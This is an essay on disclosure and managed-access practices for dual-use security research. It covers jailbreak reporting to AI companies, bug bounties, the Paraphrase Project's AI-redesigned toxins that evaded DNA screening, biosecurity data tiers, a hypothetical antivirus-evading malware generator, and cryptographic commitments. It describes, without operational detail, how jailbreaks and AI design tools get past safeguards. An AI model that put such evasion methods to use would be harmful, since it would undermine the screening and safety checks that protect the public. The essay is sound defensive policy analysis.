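Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on language-model security from 2019 to 2024, covering both attacks and defences. None reported coordinated disclosure. Readers could not get working code for 36 per cent of the papers, and about half did not discuss ethics. In many cases, companies apparently got no warning and other defenders had no code to test with.

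Several factors make the zero less damning. Many of the papers tested models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old public ones such as BERT, and it is unclear who would act on a report about these. Some teams may also have told a company without mentioning it in their paper. The review excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, which include much of the work on attacks.

Disclosure is more common in computer security generally. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers (22 per cent) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the others probably had no vulnerability to disclose, so the share among papers that had one must be higher.

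No comparable count seems to exist for the jailbreak papers of the past two years. The nearest substitute is *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), in which Alotaibi and Ahmed survey 50 papers, mostly on one family of attacks and the defences against it. They report that some teams release code openly, some withhold material under an embargo, and some include a disclosure statement, but they don't say how many do each. They take no position on which practice is right, but they call for a more uniform norm and advise researchers to consider contacting model providers before release, particularly if an attack works on commercial systems.

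### Where a report can go

Researchers who try to warn companies can find it hard to reach the right person. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one team's attempts. The team wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, received no meaningful feedback, and found no other route for reporting jailbreaks. It then sent a detailed report to individual safety researchers, whose addresses it had found on Anthropic's papers, for them to pass on to the relevant teams. It reported the problem to OpenAI through a web form and to Google through Gemini's reporting feature.

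The team is withholding its findings until the companies have had time to respond. This protects the details, but the paper's title already reveals what kind of attack works. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, as distinct from a data hazard, where the danger lies in the specific details.

A software researcher in the same position could turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A software flaw also usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw and check whether a fix exists. The team points out that AI developers often say nothing publicly about jailbreaks, which do not get CVE numbers. Other researchers therefore have little way of knowing whether a company already knows about a jailbreak or has tried to block it.

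The team's difficulty fits a wider pattern. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They found no reporting channel at 36 per cent, and only 18 per cent mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among companies that supply models, only 8 per cent lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model may receive reports it can't act on. Piao and colleagues recommend that it forward them or tell researchers whose model it uses.

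Even companies with a reporting channel often exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks in vendors' policies, only three of which treated them as eligible. One reason given in Google's policy was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That makes sense when the output is merely embarrassing, but not when the user wants help to attack somebody else, because the victim is outside the session. Google also said that a complete fix might be infeasible, and OpenAI said that problems with a model's security are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Those are reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but a company can still learn from reports of problems it can't fully fix. OpenAI was among eight vendors that took such reports through a separate, unpaid channel.

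### Bounties and their terms

Companies have long paid outsiders for reporting software flaws through bug bounties, and some now pay for flaws in AI products. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. Anthropic has offered bounties for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. But a narrow bounty doesn't help someone whose jailbreak falls outside its scope.

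The terms may also limit what a researcher can publish. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. Only 56 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaking the biology safeguards of ChatGPT agent put all prompts, responses and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

There is a good case for keeping a prompt confidential when it could help someone make a biological weapon. But a blanket confidentiality agreement can stop the finder from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Project Glasswing's original terms created this problem for software flaws, and it could be worse for jailbreaks because they often work on several companies' models. A better agreement would keep the prompts secret but let the finder warn other affected developers and, after a set date, publish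 the general result.

### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can generally test it on their own computer without asking permission. Testing a model on a company's servers carries more legal risk, even though the company can fix any flaws found there for all users at once. Lent and colleagues write that security researchers normally need explicit consent to test somebody else's systems, and a jailbreak may also break the company's terms of use.

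In the United States, the Department of Justice has advised prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for security research done in good faith. Lent and colleagues point out that this is guidance, not law. It also binds only prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher or close the researcher's account.

Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18 per cent of the others. Only about one in five of all vendors, including those with no policy, offered one.

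A safe harbour also helps only if its rules are clear. One policy prohibited "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which left researchers to guess whether a jailbreak counted as harm.

### Proposals for a common system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, companies would accept a broad range of reports and promise legal protection, and a shared service would pass each report to everyone affected.

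Five vendors in the survey by Piao and colleagues excluded some AI flaws because they could not reproduce them. The form could address this common objection by requiring the model version, the settings and the number of attempts. Those details would also have made it easy to recognise ADVERSA's single attempts as weak evidence.

The shared service would spare researchers from writing to every company separately. But every new recipient could leak the jailbreak, and some would be competitors of the company whose model the finder first noticed it in. The service could first send only a description of the problem, then release the prompt to developers who confirm that their models may be affected.

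Neither measure determines when to publish. Lent and colleagues recommend telling companies 60 to 90 days before publication and stating in the paper that this was done. This is close to the 90-day rule for software. A set date suits jailbreaks better than waiting for a fix that may never be complete, and the company can use the time to add filters or watch for attempts. For open-weight models from small developers, they suggest emailing the model paper's authors or opening an issue on the site that hosts the model. Such issues are usually public, so the finder should leave out the prompt and ask for a private contact.

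Formal standards may eventually cover some of this. MLCommons joined other experts in submitting advice on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series of standards on testing AI, and it plans to submit more. Such a standard could specify how much control a company should have over publication of results about its own model. Under MLCommons's policy, the developers of the eight open-weight systems could refuse publication only if their licences or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. A company that runs its model on its own servers can more easily cut off a tester's access. If it could also veto publication, the public might see only favourable results.

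## Restricting access to data and code

Some of the teams described so far offered their artefacts privately. Pierazzi and colleagues told readers how to request their malware tool, and MLCommons keeps its jailbreak prompts for authorised reviewers. Managed access is a formal version of this, in which someone checks each applicant's identity and purpose before sharing an artefact under stated terms. Medical researchers have long used it to protect patients' privacy, and some biologists now use it to prevent misuse.

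### The procedure

The holder first sorts the artefacts by the harm they could do. The University of Bristol's *Accessing research data held in the repository* describes a simple version of this sorting for data about people. Anyone can access open data. For restricted data, which carry a low risk of identifying someone, the requesting researcher's institution must sign an agreement. For controlled data, where the risk is higher, a committee also reviews the request.

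Applicants then show who they are and explain what they want to do. An institutional email address is weak evidence of identity, and a video call or a passport is stronger. Purpose is harder to check, and *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, lists the difficulty of verifying intent among the main obstacles to giving verified researchers wider access. A reviewer can read a grant application or call one of the applicant's colleagues, but still can't know what the applicant will do later.

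The applicant then signs terms, which can forbid sharing the artefact. The terms should also cover anything the artefact produces, such as the files that Košťál and Jureček made with a borrowed generator.

The holder can deliver the artefact as a download or keep it and let people use it remotely. With an API, a user sends queries to a model on the holder's server and receives only the answers. With a trusted research environment, approved users run their own code on the data inside it, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to study English health records, works this way. The holder can't recall a download and can record only who received it. Remote access lets the holder record each use and close an account.

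The holder should also decide at the start when to lift the restriction, for example once a fix has reached most users. Otherwise a temporary restriction can become permanent because nobody has a reason to review it.

### The Paraphrase Project

The best-documented use of managed access for a security risk began with a weakness in how companies that make DNA for laboratories screen their orders. They check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms or toxins, using software that generally looks for similarity to known natural sequences.

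In a Microsoft Research podcast, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann describe using freely available AI tools to "paraphrase" the toxin ricin while preparing a workshop case study in the autumn of 2023. They produced thousands of versions with different sequences but similar predicted shapes. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their screening software, which missed them. The team worked only on computers, so it's unclear how many of the proteins would have been toxic.

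A White House biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero-day" in AI and biosecurity, and the team modelled its response on those used in software emergencies. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, when deciding whom to tell, the team reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software, said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

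The main screening tools had a first patch within a week or two. To test whether the fix worked for proteins other than ricin, the team then generated variants of 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins), predicted about 70,000 structures, and checked whether the patched tools caught the variants most likely to work like the originals. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection. In about July 2024, after ten months of confidential work, the team told the other members of the industry's consortium about the weakness and where to get the updated software.

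Deciding what to publish took a year and a half to nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate, far longer than the first patch. The officials and biosecurity experts the team consulted were split between full openness and restraint. In December 2024, the team posted a preliminary version that left out much of the data. When it submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details it had withheld.

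The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which releases it on request. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said they asked whether publishing each item would add to what someone could already do with public tools. This test let them include more in the paper than in the preliminary version. They sorted the remaining material into three tiers.

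| Tier | Contents | Work it would spare an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The rewritten protein sequences | Setting up the tools to make them |
| Middle | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software caught | Finding out which sequences evade screening |
| Highest | The complete code | Building the whole system |

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian said the checks were designed to find reasons to exclude someone, and that most people with a reason to use the data should get it. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them.

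Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and that another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review in perpetuity. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. To Microsoft's knowledge, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

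There is no public figure for how many people have requested the material or how many requests IBBIS has granted, so it is hard to judge whether the scheme supports replication. Researchers may be getting what they need, or they may not be applying at all. Other access schemes publish such numbers. NCSES's *2025 SAP Annual Report* counts 317 applications in 2025 for confidential data held by US statistical agencies, and 1,191 since December 2022. IBBIS could publish its applications, refusals and waiting times without revealing anything dangerous.

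The restrictions probably do little to stop experts, who could build a similar system from the same public tools. They are more useful against people who could run finished code but not write it. They also don't ensure that the patches will keep working. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four patched screening tools on rewritten proteins whose DNA had been split into short pieces. Two tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and upgrades improved the other two, but the study still called for new kinds of screening because AI design tools keep changing.

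Anyone who finds a new weakness in a biosecurity sequence screening tool will probably have to warn several companies at once. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) says that flaws in these tools, unlike typical software flaws, tend to be shared between tools. A consortium that maintains a common list of dangerous sequences now coordinates the response to such flaws. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are difficult to disclose for the same reason.

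### Biosecurity Data Levels

Restricting a finished AI tool achieves little if anyone can train another on the same data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting some of the data. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from them. These levels don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

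| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of the stated purpose |
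| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | The same, plus hardware security keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use | The same, plus a trusted research environment and decoy data |
| BDL-4 | How variants become more dangerous than known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening | The same, plus facial recognition and a record of where data came from |

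A watermark is a hidden identifier that lets investigators trace a leaked file to the person who received it. Decoys are false records that a legitimate project would have no reason to open, and opening one triggers an alarm. Some of these controls aren't ready. For example, watermarks don't yet reliably survive editing, and a badly designed decoy could end up in honest research.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write clear rules, so that local committees don't have to guess what is dangerous. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, get a decision within a guaranteed time, and be able to appeal. The rules would cover only new data and would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

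### What happens when a model never sees the data

Some developers already leave virus data out of training voluntarily, and their models provide the main evidence that doing so works. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was trained without viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, and it was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. These tests measure prediction rather than the ability to design a working pathogen, so they are indirect evidence about the danger.

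Anyone with the weights can train the model on the data its developer left out. Some of the same researchers did this with Evo 2, using viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This strengthens the evidence that the data matter, but it also shows how a user can undo the developer's precaution. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, users had already done much the same to the first Evo model.

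*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reached a similar conclusion about protein models. It found that removing data was effective and weakened the targeted abilities more than others, but that the effect did not necessarily survive further training. Removing data may still be worthwhile, because restoring a missing ability often takes much more computing power than removing a safeguard added after training.

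The protection lasts only as long as outsiders can't get the missing data. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the BDL proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it online for anonymous download. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks removing data already online would probably be futile and could harm public health systems that use it. She argues for managing the large datasets that laboratories have yet to produce, because these will supply most of the data future models need.

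Restricting new data could even make it safer to release model weights openly, because further training is less of a threat if the model was never trained on the dangerous data and an attacker can't get them. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that models may not need those data. Their upper levels mostly cover experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, and some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. Many such sequences are public, and if models learn enough from them, restricting the experimental results will protect much less.

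### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Another study it cites rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source.

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The proposal combines four levels of risk with two forms of access. Users either download the full model or query it through an API.

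| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one common gene-therapy virus to avoid immunity | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
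| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, if a specific project requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

The checks become stricter at each level. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or telephone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the user must take part in a call or provide an identity document, and also show evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. To confirm a specific project, the reviewer checks grant documents or speaks to someone at the institution who knows the plans.

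API access requires weaker checks at levels 2 to 4 because the host can watch for unusual queries and keep the model's safeguards in place. Somebody who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. An API can also widen access, since users don't need their own computing equipment or the skill to install the model. Google DeepMind runs a website where anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but it gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users.

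Carter and Butchello point out that releasing the code and training data while withholding the weights may restrict very little, because a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. A developer therefore has to consider the code, data and weights together when deciding what to release.

Even at level 4, these checks are lighter than those for risky orders at DNA companies, which often require signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. A design tool produces only information. Someone still has to make the organism or toxin, and the DNA company's extra checks apply at that stage.

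Assigning the level is the hardest step. Under the framework, three features raise the level: training on new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. But there is no established way to measure the risk, and the organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed had often made ad hoc judgements. NTI plans to define its levels more precisely and build a demonstration platform with partners.

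### An illustration with a malware study

Suppose a team has built a generator that alters Windows malware to evade antivirus products, and has used it to make 5,000 working files. The assignments below are invented for illustration. They use NTI's levels but not its definitions of risk, because a protein design does nothing until somebody makes the protein, whereas a working malware file can do harm as soon as it runs. A malware file therefore needs stricter control than a biological design of similar novelty.

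| Artefact | Level | Release | When to lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores and extracted features | 1 | Public download | No restriction |
| Disarmed copies of the original malware | 2 | Download for people with a confirmed affiliation | When most antivirus products detect the originals |
| The 5,000 working files | 3 | Download for identified researchers who state a reason and agree not to share them | When most products detect these files |
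| The generator's source code | 4 | Download only for a specific project, or remote use | When products reliably catch new files it makes |

The team would give antivirus companies the working files before it opened the scheme. It would also leave the original files' hashes out of the public features, so that nobody could use the hashes to look up the live files.

Suppose a doctoral student with no publications wants to know whether her detector can withstand the generator. The team can let her test it without giving her the code. She uploads her detector to the team's server, the generator attacks it, and she receives the detection rate and the features of the files her detector missed. Her supervisor confirms the project, and the server keeps a record. If she later needs the code to study why the attack works, she applies again under the stricter rule.

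The team has to be careful about what the server accepts, because criminals would not need the code if users could upload malware and download an altered version. NTI's weaker checks for remote use make sense for this generator only if no working malware leaves the server.

The team also needs to check regularly whether the conditions for lifting the restrictions have been met. It might scan the 5,000 files every six months with its own copies of the leading products and publish the results. It might release the files within a year but keep the generator restricted, because a product that detects those files can still miss new ones from the generator.

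### Who gets access

Checks on an applicant's legitimacy can easily become checks on their status. FITBIR, a US government database of brain-injury research, requires applicants to be permanent employees at about the level of a tenure-track professor. Postdoctoral fellows and trainees can't apply themselves, and applicants can't use a public email address. The rule makes a senior person accountable for the data, but a junior researcher without a willing supervisor can't get access. Carter and Butchello warn that such criteria favour rich, established institutions over new ones and over researchers in poorer countries.

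They suggest accepting a reasonable explanation in place of a well-known affiliation, having a person make the decision, and keeping access cheap or free. IBBIS already accepts such explanations. Leaving decisions to people can cause problems, though. Scientists have complained that the committees controlling genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months and that some of their decisions seem arbitrary. Written reasons and an independent appeal would help with arbitrary decisions, but not with delay, and they wouldn't help scientists who are afraid to give their names. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study.

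### Why researchers might not bother

Academics gain little from restricting their own work. Most journals and many funders require open data, and a US national laboratory with a restricted model of how epidemics spread told Carter and Butchello that it had very few journals to choose from. A small organisation must also pay for lawyers, hosting and staff to check applicants. One organisation, which Carter and Butchello don't name but whose case study closely matches the Paraphrase Project, expected to spend time verifying every user.

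The acceptance by *Science* showed that a team can restrict its data and still publish in a leading journal. Managed access can also benefit researchers. One foundation in the case studies temporarily restricts new datasets so that their creators can publish or file patents first. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared research environment that small laboratories could use. Without such funding, other teams may struggle to copy a scheme that depended on an endowment from Microsoft.

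### Data in an outbreak

Delay matters most when a new disease is spreading. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the BDL proposal to the start of the pandemic. Researchers shared the virus's genome openly on 10 January 2020, and within weeks others were studying how it enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

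Ordinary review times would have been a serious obstacle. FITBIR's *Access Data* gives about ten working days for a decision. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for requests to use restricted sequences with the research organisation's AI models, allows up to 30 days. A 30-day wait would have taken about half the time between the release of the genome and the declaration of a pandemic.

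As an exception to the BDL proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues say that policymakers should lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the version in *Science*, gives this task to expert panels. But a panel would have to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. In January 2020, for example, nobody knew that the new virus would cause a pandemic.

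An automatic exception would be faster. For example, the restriction could lapse whenever health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people, unless a panel objects within a day or two. This would sometimes release dangerous data about an outbreak that soon died out, and nobody could take the data back. But an exception that needs a committee meeting first would often come too late for the people designing the first tests and vaccines.

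### Leaks and substitutes

Access restrictions can fail if an approved user shares a password or a file, or if an impostor passes the checks. The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each user independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a download in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 18 per cent with 20 users (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 63 per cent with 100. Fair access and secrecy therefore conflict when every approved user gets a copy.

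Logs and watermarks can help to identify who leaked a file, which may deter some people, but they can't recover it. Remote use avoids most of the conflict between wide access and preventing leaks, because many people can work with an artefact while only the holder has a copy. It costs more to run and makes the holder's server a more valuable target. The cost seems justified for the most dangerous artefacts, but usually not for a disarmed sample of old malware.

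An attacker may not need a leak if AI can rebuild the artefact from what the developer has published. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test that AISI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio to measure this ability. AISI expects AI agents to get better at the task, which could undermine managed access even if every approved user obeys the rules. Restricting the code would then offer little protection if the developer had published the full method.

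## Withholding the details of a finding and proving that it exists

A developer who fears that others could rebuild a tool from its published method can withhold the method as well. Outsiders then have only the developer's word that the finding is real. That may be acceptable during a 90-day embargo, but some weaknesses, especially in encryption, take years to fix. Few organisations will start expensive repairs because of a rumour. Cryptography offers two ways to make a secret finding checkable. A researcher can publish a hash commitment, which lets them prove later what they had written down by a certain date, or use a zero-knowledge proof to prove now that an attack works without showing how.

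### A hash commitment, step by step

A hash commitment uses a hash, the same kind of short code that identifies malware files. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose a researcher discovers the factory code that still opens a hotel safe. The example uses a made-up hash and random string.

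| Step | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write | Puts the finding in a file | "The Model 5 safe opens with 4071." |
| 2. Add a random string | Appends 32 characters drawn at random from 0–9 and a–f | 9c02e7… |
| 3. Publish the hash | Hashes the whole file and posts the result where others keep dated copies | e81b… on 3 March |
| 4. Reveal | Publishes the exact file once hotels have changed the code | 1 June |
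| 5. Verify | Nothing; anyone can hash the file and compare | e81b… again, so the file existed by 3 March |

Without the random string, someone who suspected a factory code could write the same sentence with each of the 10,000 four-digit codes, hash them all in under a second and see which one matched. With the string, they would also have to guess which of 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible strings was used. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The researcher must keep the string secret until the reveal and save an exact copy of the file, because losing a single space changes the hash.

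A matching hash proves only that the file existed by the date the hash became public. The file's claim about the safe could still be false. The hash also doesn't show who made the discovery or whether anyone warned the manufacturer. A researcher who knew nothing could publish 10,000 hashes, one for each possible code, and later reveal only the file that turned out to be right. To detect this, readers need to know how many hashes the researcher published and what happened to the others.

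### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws deals with that trick fairly well. On 2 November 2026 it contained 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes. According to Anthropic (2026), each hash covers a file with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If it withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list with a note, so outsiders can count the commitments it has dropped.

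Anthropic reveals each ledger entry in stages. Until Anthropic reports the finding to the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and normally publishes the file, so anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

Outsiders can't check an entry until that last stage, because a hash of a file describing a serious flaw looks like a hash of any other file. The dates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Anyone who wants an independent date needs an archived copy of the page. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, it doesn't publish the file, so outsiders can never check that entry.

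Anthropic doesn't list a random string among the contents of the hashed file. This probably matters little for a full report, since someone would have to guess the whole description character for character. But Anthropic leaves fields empty if it doesn't know their contents or chooses not to commit to them, and a nearly empty file would be easier to guess. Adding a random string would take almost no effort.

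These limits are tolerable for an ordinary software flaw because researchers usually reveal the details within months. A hash is much less useful for a weakness that takes years to fix, because it gives nobody a reason to act until the details are revealed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and tells them nothing else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend, and she wants to convince him that they are different colours. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball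 is red.

Computers can do this without the back and forth, by running a program on a secret input and producing a proof that it ran correctly and gave a certain result. The security company Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. To prove that an attack exists, a researcher replaces the adding program with one that tests the attack.

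### Google's secret circuits

Google's quantum computing group used this method in March 2026 for an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography, but none exists yet. The size needed depends on the circuit, which is the list of operations the computer carries out.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two circuits that need far smaller machines than earlier designs. One uses at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. A suitable machine would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, and would finish in minutes.

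The team withheld the circuits, arguing that quantum computing had advanced far enough for researchers to stop publishing the details of better attacks, particularly because the cryptography is so difficult to replace. But defenders still needed a trustworthy estimate of how soon the threat would arrive. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that an unsupported estimate could itself damage a cryptocurrency, whose value depends partly on public confidence. They consulted the US government and published a zero-knowledge proof. Earlier demonstrations of such proofs for security flaws appear to have used previously reported flaws.

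The secret input was a circuit for the attack's central step, which the full attack repeats. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and gates. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one input in a thousand would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing that many random tests. Readers learned the counts and that the circuit had passed.

In April, Trail of Bits found bugs in the testing program behind Google's proof and used them to produce a false proof that Google's checker accepted. The false proof appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google fixed the bugs, and its own claims were unaffected. But anyone relying on such a proof has to trust the software behind it, and fewer people can judge that software than can judge an ordinary paper.

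The secret lasted 63 days. On 2 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with circuits he had worked out independently. The table compares the central step.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
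| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly." *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) summarises Gidney's reasons. The team had already published the main technique in an October 2025 paper. Announcing a secret solution drew more attention to the problem than ordinary publication would have. Rivals also knew that a solution existed, and knowing this can be the hardest part of finding one. Anyone willing to use threats knew whom to threaten.

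This is the idea hazard that Bostrom described, and a zero-knowledge proof makes it worse. Rivals might doubt a bare claim, but from a proof they learn that the search will succeed and how good the answer can be. A researcher considering such a proof should first ask whether an expert could work out the method from earlier papers.

The failure did little harm. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, so nobody could have run the circuits during those 63 days, and publishing them in March would not have given anyone a usable attack. The method would be more useful for an attack that works on today's computers. Trail of Bits argues that even then it can't replace later disclosure, because defenders and other researchers need the details.

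### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Later that year, AI companies found a weakness that attackers may be able to exploit without a quantum computer. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that both breaks codes and protects government communications, said in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. It called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat", in a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

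Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

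They also offered no hash commitment or zero-knowledge proof, so the public had to rely on officials. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Someone who can break encryption keys can normally prove it more simply by solving a public test key, because anyone can check the answer without learning the method. But according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had not broken any encryption, though they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

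A hash commitment would have taken little effort. It could later settle who had found what, though it would also show a date by which they had found it.

### How much stayed secret

Experts guessed the affected system almost at once. The NSA's guidance listed several encryption methods for operators to find and remove. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the list that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum computers, he also reasoned that the attack ran on ordinary ones.

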